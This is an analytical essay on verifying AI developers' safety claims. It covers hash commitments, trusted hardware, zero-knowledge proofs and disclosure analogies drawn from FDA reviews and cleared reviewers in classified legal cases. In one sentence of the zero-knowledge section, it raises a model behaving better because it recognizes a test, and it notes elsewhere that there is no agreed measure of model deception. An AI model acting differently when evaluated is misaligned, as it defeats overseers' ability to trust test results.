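Developers left out much of this information in the spring of 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. All three graders had helped write the standard, though they asked the companies to comment on the grades. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were only partly satisfied, and seven were not satisfied by any. No report gave a sample question, for instance, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

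The omissions could change how a reader judged the risk. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in such general terms that readers couldn't tell whether it tested factual recall or the ability to plan. Infohazards don't easily explain either omission, because the experts' scores were already public and Anthropic could have printed one question with the dangerous parts removed.

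These reports are more than a year old, but some omissions in 2026 were just as hard to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the number of previously unknown flaws appeared only in the announcement and a blog post, not in the cybersecurity section of the model's 244-page system card. A count wouldn't help anyone exploit a flaw. Anthropic did have a good reason to withhold the details of the flaws, and it offered outsiders a partial substitute.

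### Publishing a hash now and the document later

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their vagueness made some claims hard to verify, so they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files they were keeping secret. One file concerned a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud computer.

1. The researchers had a file that, according to them, demonstrated a flaw in this software that nobody had fixed yet.
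2. They ran the file through SHA3-224, a public formula that turns any file into 56 characters.
3. They published the result, b63304b28375c023abaa305e68f19f3f8ee14516dd463a72a2e30853, and kept the file. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file like this from its hash.
4. They promised to publish the file once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.
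5. Anyone can then run the published file through the same formula. If the 56 characters match, it is the file the researchers had in April. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one.

Until the researchers publish the file, outsiders know almost nothing about it. Carlini and colleagues conceded that their files could be empty. The 15 hashes that Anthropic listed in the post rule this out, because an empty file always has the same hash, beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 begins that way. But outsiders couldn't tell the hash of a page of gibberish from the hash of a real exploit.

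Anthropic later extended the idea to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). The newest, committed on November 1, showed only a date and a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b, because Anthropic hadn't yet told the software's maintainers about the flaw. For an entry from the day before, Anthropic had already sent the maintainers a report, so the entry also showed that Claude and an outside security firm had both rated the flaw "high". Anthropic names the software only when the disclosure period ends, and normally publishes the original file at the same time.

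According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks any entry it withdraws. Without this rule, a company could publish hashes of a hundred guesses, reveal the ten that turned out to be right and delete the rest. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or listed the hash. An outsider who wants to be sure of a date has to find an old copy of the page.

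Outsiders can also check whether the company publishes withheld findings on time. About three weeks after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day limit and still secret. Garrity also found the policy unclear, because it allowed extensions and referred to a separate 45-day wait after a patch. Another complaint was that the ledger left out the one officially numbered flaw from the original announcement, though that flaw was on the dashboard by November. By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 percent.

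The main reason to believe these figures is outside review, not the hashes. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings, reproduced the flaws themselves, and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic engaged those firms, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without their check. Still, people who had seen the secret material judged whether the flaws were real, which a hash can't show.

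AI developers could use hashes in the same way for biological tests. Before testing a model, a developer could publish the hash of its 200 questions. Afterwards it would show the questions only to an external reviewer, who would check that they matched the hash. A match would show that the developer had not replaced the hard questions after seeing the results. A hash alone does not hide a short secret. If a developer published the hash of a file containing only "61 percent", anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the match in under a second. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

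There is no need to hash a decision rule. The rule isn't dangerous, so the developer can simply publish it before the test.

### Running the test in protected hardware

A matching hash doesn't show that anyone ran the test. Some processors can provide evidence of that through a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A test could work like this:

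1. The developer and an outside tester agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and grades the answers. They publish the program but not the questions.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and calculates its hash.
3. The program calculates the hashes of the model and the questions, runs the test and produces a score.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes and the score, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
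5. Outsiders check the signature and compare the program's hash with the published program.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a way to test a model without giving the tester a copy or showing the developer the questions. Their prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

The slowdown from this protection can be small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024). For most typical requests it was less than 7 percent, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), hardly slowed down at all. A developer therefore can't easily cite expense as a reason to avoid the protection, although engineers would need some time to adapt a complicated test.

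Security is a bigger problem. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 worth of equipment to intercept data traveling to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections and could use them to forge signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a remote hacker wouldn't have, but a developer would if it owned the server used to check its own claim. The test would be more convincing in a data center that the developer doesn't control.

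Even a genuine statement covers only the model that the program loaded. Outsiders would need similar statements from the released product, including for its filters and instructions, to know that the public is using the same model. A developer could also run the test twenty times and publish only the best score, unless the program records every run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. It relies on mathematics instead of a protected chip. An AI developer might prove that the model with a particular hash answered a given set of 1,000 requests, and that the developer's published grading program counted 980 of the answers as refusals, without revealing the model's parameters.

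A model produces its answers through a huge number of simple calculations. The developer records the intermediate results and turns them into polynomials, which are expressions like x² + 3x + 2 but much longer. It builds them so that two of them are identical if every calculation was correct and differ if any was wrong. The developer must commit to the polynomials, much as Anthropic committed to its files, before it knows at which values a checker will test them.

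Two different polynomials of degree d, meaning that the highest power of x is d, can have the same value at no more than d points. If the checker picks one point at random from p possibilities, then:

P(a false record passes) ≤ d ÷ p

With a polynomial of degree one million and 2^61 possible points, a false claim has less than a 1 in 2 trillion chance of passing the check at a random point. The checker needs only a few values and doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. The developer masks those values with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the model. In practice, a hash of the developer's own commitments usually determines the point, so no checker has to be present when the proof is made, and anyone can verify it later.

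*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), by Tobin South and colleagues, shows how a developer can prove that a model achieved a stated test score while keeping its parameters secret. For large models, the main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced proofs for runs of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one run of the largest model took just under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

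One such machine would need more than ten days to produce proofs for 1,000 requests at 15 minutes each. A large developer could divide the work among many machines, and newer methods may be faster. But the most advanced models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, and in some tests they work for hours, so proving everything they did would take much more computation. For now, zero-knowledge proofs seem better suited to a short, important test than to a developer's whole set of evaluations.

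### Choosing the test and drawing the conclusion

Suppose the developer in the invented example uses all of these tools. It publishes the hash of its 1,000 harmful requests in advance, runs the test in someone else's protected hardware and adds a zero-knowledge proof. Outsiders could then be almost certain that the filter blocked 980 of the requests, but they still wouldn't know whether the requests resembled what real attackers would try. The proof would be valid even if the testers had missed an entire type of attack. The verified score would also be misleading if the model behaved better because it recognized the test.

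A developer can prove even less about the trial with forty novices, because much of what matters is how people behaved. It can prove that a program correctly counted 3 successes in one group and 2 in the other, but not that the novices tried hard or that nobody in the second group secretly used the model. Whether a difference of one person justifies a release depends on statistics and on how much risk is acceptable, and people can settle that only by reading the argument and objecting to it.

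OpenAI's o3 shows how a correct score can mislead. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology questions that each had one correct choice, and both models scored 59 percent. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, according to Reed and colleagues. A zero-knowledge proof of the original result would have confirmed that the two models scored the same, even though o3 was in fact better. OpenAI had at least included a harmless sentence stating which format it used, which let outsiders work out why the results differed.

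## What published drug reviews showed that company statements did not

For decades, drug regulators have published the reasoning behind many of their decisions. Researchers have compared those documents with what companies and journals told the public about the same drugs, and the comparisons provide good evidence of what information is lost when sellers describe their own products.

### How the FDA decides

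A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits its laboratory, animal and human studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the trials that went badly. It usually hands over the data on individual patients too, which lets the agency's staff redo the company's calculations. The decision then goes through these steps:

1. Specialists write separate reviews. A physician weighs benefits against harms, a statistician reanalyzes the trials, and others cover toxicology, dosing and manufacturing.
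2. A team leader and a division director pull the reviews together and recommend a decision.
3. A senior official signs the decision, and can overrule the specialists.
4. If the answer is yes, the agency posts the reviews online. If it is no, the agency sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists what is wrong with the application and often what would fix it.

A 2007 law requires the FDA to post its reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval. The reviews must include a summary that notes disagreements within the review team and explains how officials resolved them. Nobody, including the reviewer's managers, may alter a specialist's review once it is final.

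The FDA keeps manufacturing methods, other trade secrets and patients' personal information confidential. Until 2025 it also withheld its refusal letters unless it later approved the drug. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project*, a guide for researchers who search approval reviews for unpublished trials, warns that the agency sometimes posts documents late and has few for drugs approved before 1997.

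The European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) noted. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it also publishes companies' clinical reports, whether or not it approves the drug. The company proposes redactions and the agency decides whether to accept them. The agency suspended most of this work at the end of 2018, during its Brexit move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023, starting with new active substances. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the release of such reports to people who request them, and ruled that a company objecting to release must explain specifically how release would harm it. Outsiders can therefore often read more of a company's own evidence in Europe than in the United States, where they can often read more of the regulator's independent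 reanalysis.

### Sixty-one refusals and the press releases about them

When the FDA's refusal letters were confidential, the public usually learned the agency's reasons only from the company. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, could read the letters and compare them with the companies' statements. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), published in the BMJ, covered all 61 applications that first received a refusal letter from the agency's main drug center between August 2008 and June 2013. Lurie and colleagues split each letter into separate statements and looked for matching statements in the company's press release.

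For 11 of the 61 letters, there was no press release at all. For another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015). So in 24 cases, or 39 percent, nobody could have learned any of the FDA's reasons from a press release. RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, from a professional association for people who work in drug regulation, gives the more detailed counts:

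| What the FDA wrote | How often it appeared in the letters | How often a press release matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| A statement about whether the drug works | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| A statement about safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| A call for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| A higher death rate among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 |

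The average letter contained about 11 statements, and companies disclosed one or two of them. A minor manufacturing problem counts the same as a serious safety concern in that total, so some omissions are easy to excuse, but leaving out a higher death rate is much harder to justify. In some trials the higher rate may have been due to chance, but people deciding whether to join the next trial would have wanted to know about it.

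Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the statements companies did make were "typically accurate". The FDA later cited Lurie's study when it accused companies of often misrepresenting its reasons, a stronger claim than what Lurie found. The weaker finding is more worrying for AI because California's ban on false or misleading statements does little to stop a company from leaving out most of what its reviewers found.

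Readers of Lurie's study could not check its counts, because the letters were still secret. The FDA also had an interest in the result. In 2010, an FDA task force had proposed publishing refusal letters, and *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, by the lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015), described a campaign by the agency to release them.

Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an application because it is too deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), also from the FDA, examined 103 of these refusals. Companies announced 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the agency's 644 reasons.

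### The antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

Doctors who relied on medical journals could get the wrong idea of how well even an FDA-approved drug worked. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and several colleagues published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used the agency's reviews to list 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial.

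The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, 22 of these were never published, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and only three appeared with the result the FDA had found. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 94 percent of them apparently successful, while the FDA's reviewers counted 51 percent of all 74 trials as successful.

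Researchers can turn a negative trial into a positive article by changing which result they emphasize. Before a trial starts, they name a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* looked at 105 antidepressant trials and found that some articles left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one. Without the FDA's reviews, outsiders could not have known that those trials had failed on their original primary outcomes.

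Selective reporting also made the drugs look more effective. Across the 12 drugs, patients on a drug improved more than patients on a placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was about a third larger. The gap varied widely by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect was 10 percent smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41 percent smaller for nefazodone.

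All 12 drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so the study doesn't show that any of the approvals were wrong. But a patient deciding whether a drug is worth its side effects needs to know how well it works, and can't learn that from the approval. Turner's team also couldn't tell how many of the missing trials the companies never submitted to a journal and how many the journals rejected.

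Reporting has improved since. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and 30 trials. Journals published all 15 positive trials, and 7 of the 15 others, with the result the FDA had found. The difference in effect size between journals and FDA data was 0.05, half the earlier figure. Between the two comparisons, researchers began to face requirements to register trials in advance and report results. Those rules may explain the improvement, but four drugs are too few to be sure.

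### Approvals over the specialists' objections

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 percent, while the other showed no benefit.

In November 2020, before it decided on the drug, the FDA published a favorable assessment from its clinical staff and a critical one from its statistician, and gave both to a panel of outside advisers. The agency asked the advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

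The agency then approved the drug on a different basis. Aducanumab clears the protein amyloid from the brain, and officials considered this reasonably likely to help patients. Reviews the FDA posted later that month showed that the head of its biostatistics office had objected in writing, and that senior officials had turned to the amyloid argument only that spring, when colleagues doubted the case for an ordinary approval.

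The Cleveland Clinic and other hospitals declined to give patients aducanumab, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it was abandoning the drug. The hospitals and Medicare had seen the trial results and the panel's vote as well as the reviews, so their decisions can't be attributed to the reviews alone. The reviews also didn't reveal everything. A congressional investigation found in 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had failed to document some of their contacts.

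Disagreement within the FDA was even sharper over Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for biological products, approved it in June 2023 for four- and five-year-olds, although the agency's reviewers had recommended rejecting it. Marks relied on evidence that the therapy makes muscles produce a shortened version of the protein patients lack.

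Four months later, Sarepta reported that a larger trial had missed its main goal. After a year, treated children did not score significantly better than untreated ones on a scale of movement. In June 2024 Marks nevertheless extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. The posted memos showed that he had again overruled the reviewers and had also overruled two senior officials. He gave more weight to secondary results, such as how quickly children could get up from the floor.

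Marks had the authority to approve Elevidys over reviewers' objections and explained his decision, and families facing a fatal disease may reasonably accept weak evidence. The memos let them see how weak some specialists thought the evidence was. They could not have learned of that disagreement from a statement that the FDA had "approved" Elevidys.

In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. The FDA restricted the therapy to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning. The dissenting reviewers' main objection was that Sarepta hadn't shown the therapy worked, so the deaths don't prove them right.

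### Publishing the refusals too

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing refusal letters in bulk, starting with more than 200 about applications it had since approved. In September it posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters soon after sending them.

Companies now have to describe a refusal knowing that people may soon read the letter. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, describes a company that kept insisting it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. When Baral obtained the letter and meeting minutes, she found that the agency's position had been clear and consistent. She has the impression that companies now disclose more, though she hasn't seen anyone measure it. Disc Medicine, for example, published its refusal letter when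 it announced the decision in February 2026. In *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warns drug companies that investors may cite any discrepancy between a company's statement and the letter in a lawsuit.

In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA through the law firm Covington & Burling, and the agency stopped releasing new drug rejection letters. The company wanted the agency to involve drugmakers more before publication and to redact all confidential information, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). In June Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the agency's own regulations, as RAPS's *Expert* reported. The FDA maintains on its *Complete Response Letters* page that freedom of information law and its existing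 regulations give it the authority to publish them.

In July the agency confirmed the pause and then posted 14 letters within days. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October to end the presumption that even the existence of an application is confidential. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause.

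The FDA refused Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug ivonescimab the next day, and a cell therapy from Capricor a week later. *Five-ish Lessons From The Latest CRLs* (Hobbs, 2026) reported that the agency had posted both letters by December 2. Summit had announced that the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in survival, and that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. Investors can now compare that account with the letter. The agency is still publishing its refusals, but it has stopped before and could stop again.

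Redaction also takes work. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff needed to redact them, not objections from industry. In *An Incomplete Response*, a 2026 column in Life Science Leader, Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner argues that the agency still hasn't solved this problem.

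### Whether publication has done harm

When the FDA considered publishing refusal letters in 2010, the eye-care company Bausch + Lomb warned that doing so could expose confidential trial designs and endanger innovative research. GSK, a much larger drugmaker, supported publication as long as the agency withheld details that would seriously harm a company's competitive position. The FDA now argues in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that openness speeds up innovation. Companies can learn from each other's failures, but a drug often takes a decade or more to develop, so it is too early to know how publishing the refusals has affected innovation.

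Approval reviews have been online for much longer. American Action Forum's *Novel drug and biologic development* reports that an average of just under 56 new drugs and biological products were approved each year over the past decade. It is hard to argue that publishing the reviews has severely harmed the industry, though more products might have been approved if the reviews had stayed secret.

AI developers could fairly reply that drug companies have better protection against copying. A patent stops rivals from selling a copy of a drug even when they know what is in it, while AI developers rely heavily on secrecy. This difference strengthens their case for keeping training methods secret, but not their case for withholding test results or release criteria.

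The effect on candor is harder to measure. The FDA's statisticians criticized aducanumab bluntly although they knew the public might read their reviews, so publication doesn't stop all reviewers from being candid. But nobody can count the doubts that other reviewers left out. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies will write their applications differently, and the FDA its letters, now that refusals are public. He expects both sides to adapt within a couple of years. Some frank discussion may move into meetings, whose minutes companies are very reluctant to release.

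### What carries over to AI developers

Before asking the FDA to approve a drug, a company's own staff decide that it is safe and effective enough, but nobody accepts their decision as a substitute for the FDA's. An AI developer's internal review is much closer to that staff decision than to a regulator's review, because the reviewers work for the company selling the product and no law makes that company wait for anyone else's approval.

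An FDA approval would be worth more than an AI developer's internal approval even if the agency published nothing, because the FDA can demand data and keep a drug off the market, and it often refuses approval. RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* reported a finding by the consultancy Avalere Health that 37 percent of drugs and biological products received a refusal letter in the 2018–2022 review cycle, although many of them later won approval. The FDA isn't perfectly independent, since fees from drug companies pay for much of its review work, but it doesn't earn more when a drug sells well.

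Drug reviewers also have methods that most specialists accept, such as comparing treated patients with a control group on an outcome that the researchers chose in advance. AI testers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model would deceive its developers. So a published AI safety argument would settle less than a published drug review. An approval without the argument would settle even less, because more of the decision rests on the reviewers' judgment.

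Lurie's method would work almost unchanged for AI developers. An external reviewer could list every concern in the internal reports on a model, count how many appear in its system card, and publish only the totals. The totals would reveal no attack methods or training secrets, just as Lurie revealed none of the confidential letters. If a system card mentioned only 14 percent of the concerns, outsiders would know not to rely on it.

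The antidepressant study would be harder to repeat for AI. Turner could find the missing trials because companies had to tell the FDA about all of them. Nobody outside an AI developer has a complete list of the tests it ran, so outsiders can't tell which ones it left out. Developers could fix this by registering important tests in advance, as drug researchers now do with trials.

They could also copy the rule that made the Elevidys dispute public. If OpenAI had to publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the chief executive's reasons for overruling any of them, outsiders could tell a contested release from a unanimous one.

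But AI developers would have to publish much faster than drug researchers did. Turner's first study came out in 2008, more than five years after the FDA approved the last of the 12 antidepressants, and it was useful because doctors were still prescribing them. Developers often replace a model within months. If outsiders need years to discover what a system card left out, most users will have moved on to a model they know just as little about.

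## How cleared reviewers stand in for the public in classified matters

Drug regulators can publish most of their reasoning, but governments keep some safety evidence entirely secret, such as how a particular warhead behaves in a fire. They usually let a few people with security clearances examine the material and report a verdict, which everyone else has to take on trust. Whether that trust is sensible depends mainly on who chose the reviewers, what they saw and published, and whether anyone argued the other side.

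### An accident report that no judge read

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment on a test flight crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The crash killed nine men, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that it could not hand over its files "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. According to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953*, the Air Force would not let even the trial judge read the files in private. The judge then ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

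The justices reversed that ruling by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which is still the leading American case on state secrets. The majority set out how judges should handle such a claim:

1. The head of the department that holds the secret must make the claim formally, after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge decides from the circumstances whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets.
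3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that the danger exists, the evidence stays secret, and the judge should not insist on reading it, even alone.

The plane had been testing secret equipment, so the justices thought the report might well mention it. They also thought the widows could question the surviving crew instead. They accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report, and the widows settled for about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

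The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers came across it online in 2000. Inside the Air Force (2003), a trade newsletter, reviewed the papers and found no obviously sensitive material. The Air Force's investigators had concluded that the service failed to carry out orders to modify the plane's exhaust assembly, where the fire apparently started, and failed to brief the civilians on emergency procedures. These findings were very useful to the widows and embarrassing to the Air Force.

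The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court turned them down in 2005. Judge Aldisert, in the *Opinion of the Court*, treated the case as a claim of "fraud upon the court", which is extremely hard to prove. The judges found an "obviously reasonable" reading under which the Air Force had told the truth. According to the Reporters Committee's *Court Rejects Fraud Claim in 1953 State Secrets Ruling*, they thought the papers could have revealed then-secret information about the equipment and the mission. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

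The appeals court may well have been right that the Air Force didn't lie. But the passage about the exhaust assembly didn't have to stay secret in 1953, even if a few lines about the mission did. A judge who read the report would have seen that the two could be separated. Nobody separated them, because the only people who had read the report worked for the organization the widows were suing. An AI developer that withholds a whole safety argument because parts of it are dangerous asks outsiders for the same kind of trust.

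Judges have often been less deferential since then. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court read the government's classified statements before voting six to five to dismiss a suit by men who said a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. But Reynolds still allows a judge to accept a secrecy claim without reading such statements.

### The physicists who checked the warheads

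In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel, and the other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. Because Congress appointed them, they did not answer to the Energy Department, which designs the warheads, or to the Pentagon, which deploys them.

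The panel could study classified warhead designs and the weapons laboratories' latest calculations. A warhead contains ordinary explosives that compress its nuclear material. Under the government's safety standard, if these explosives go off at a single point by accident, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The laboratories had recently used faster computers to simulate such accidents in three dimensions, and found that some warheads were riskier than their designers had believed.

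Drell, Foster and Townes delivered a classified report and published an unclassified one that December. Readers of the public version learned that only about a quarter of the stockpile used a type of explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. They also learned that the W88 warheads on the Navy's new Trident II missile used a more sensitive explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it, the propellant might set off the warheads and scatter plutonium, or possibly cause a nuclear explosion.

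The panel explained why the Navy had accepted this. The safer explosive is heavier for the same energy, and the more energetic propellant gave the missile greater range. The public report left out the design details and simulations, so readers still had to trust the panel about how likely an accident was, but they could follow its reasoning and dispute the trade-off. The government later considered a redesign and decided the added safety wasn't worth the cost, so the W88 still uses the sensitive explosive.

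Drell and his colleagues knew the weapons establishment well. Foster had spent much of his career in it, and no member of the panel had the job of arguing that the weapons were worse than the laboratories thought. Their work is convincing because they reported serious faults in weapons that the government's own reviewers had accepted, and explained those faults in terms that physicists without clearances could discuss. A panel that announced only that the arsenal was acceptably safe would have told the public much less.

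AI developers could have an external reviewer write two reports, as the panel did. The full version would go to the company and a regulator, and the public version would cover the same faults without the attack methods. The reviewer, not the company, would need to write the public version.

### What the government must tell a suspect

Britain's highest court has decided how much a person needs to know about secret evidence to answer it. Under a 2005 law, the home secretary could place a control order on someone suspected of involvement in terrorism without charging them. The order could include a curfew, an electronic tag and limits on whom the person met. A judge reviewed each order and could read all the secret evidence, as could a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who argued the suspect's side in closed hearings. Once special advocates had read the secret evidence, they could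 not discuss the case with the suspect without permission.

This arrangement was far better than the one in *Reynolds* because it had an independent judge, full access and an opponent. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), nine judges still ruled unanimously that it wasn't enough. Lord Phillips held that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. The government may withhold its sources and the details of its evidence. But if it gives the suspect only general assertions and relies decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair, "however cogent the case based on the closed materials may be".

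Suppose a witness says in secret evidence that the suspect met a bomb-maker in Manchester one afternoon in May. The special advocate can ask whether the witness is reliable, but doesn't know that the suspect spent that afternoon in a hospital in Leeds. The suspect won't know to mention this unless told about the alleged meeting. Lord Phillips quoted an earlier judge, Robert Megarry, who warned that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not".

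Lord Hoffmann accepted the rule only because the European Court of Human Rights had already decided the point. He thought that decision was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders. A few months later the government revoked AF's order rather than tell him more, which was a bad result if he really was dangerous. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court limited the rule. It held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination had no absolute right to the gist of the secret evidence, because his liberty was not at stake.

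People at risk from an AI model aren't suspects, so this rule gives them no legal rights against a developer. But they resemble AF in one way that matters, because they know facts that the reviewers don't. A gist should let them notice when one of those facts contradicts the argument. For the invented trial with forty novices, it might read:

> We considered whether this model helps untrained people break into company networks. Three of 20 people succeeded with the model and 2 of 20 without it. We had decided beforehand to allow a difference of 10 percentage points. We assumed that companies install security updates within a week. Two of our nine reviewers objected that the trial was too small. We have withheld the attack tasks and the details of one weakness in our monitoring, and an external reviewer has read both.

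A statistician can dispute the size of the trial, and a hospital that takes six months to install updates can say that the assumption doesn't hold there. Nobody could challenge "our testing found that the model gives attackers only limited help" in either way, because it is a general assertion of the kind Lord Phillips rejected. The gist would give an attacker almost no help, although mentioning the weakness in monitoring might encourage some people to look for it.

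Sometimes even a gist will be too dangerous to disclose. In such cases, the British government had to choose between disclosing more and giving up the control order. For an AI developer, the equivalent of giving up the order would be holding the model back. That seems too strict for a small risk, but not for one that could kill many people who never agreed to it.

### Judges who heard only one side

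Special advocates have no regular counterpart in the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Its judges are ordinary federal judges with secure jobs who read classified material, but they normally hear only from the government, and the person under surveillance almost never finds out. Since 2015 the court has been able to ask for an independent lawyer's views in important cases, though it usually doesn't.

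In October 2016 the FBI asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court approved the application and three renewals. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of all four, based on the FBI's internal files and interviews with the people involved. Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

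Some of the omissions would have changed how a judge read the rest of the application. The FBI presented Page's past dealings with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious but left out that he had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about some of those dealings. In the renewals, it did not tell the court that a key source had contradicted parts of the reports the application relied on. An FBI lawyer also altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so.

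Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not shown enough to justify the surveillance. The court had wrongly approved them because the FBI had left out facts, not because the judges were careless with what they were given.

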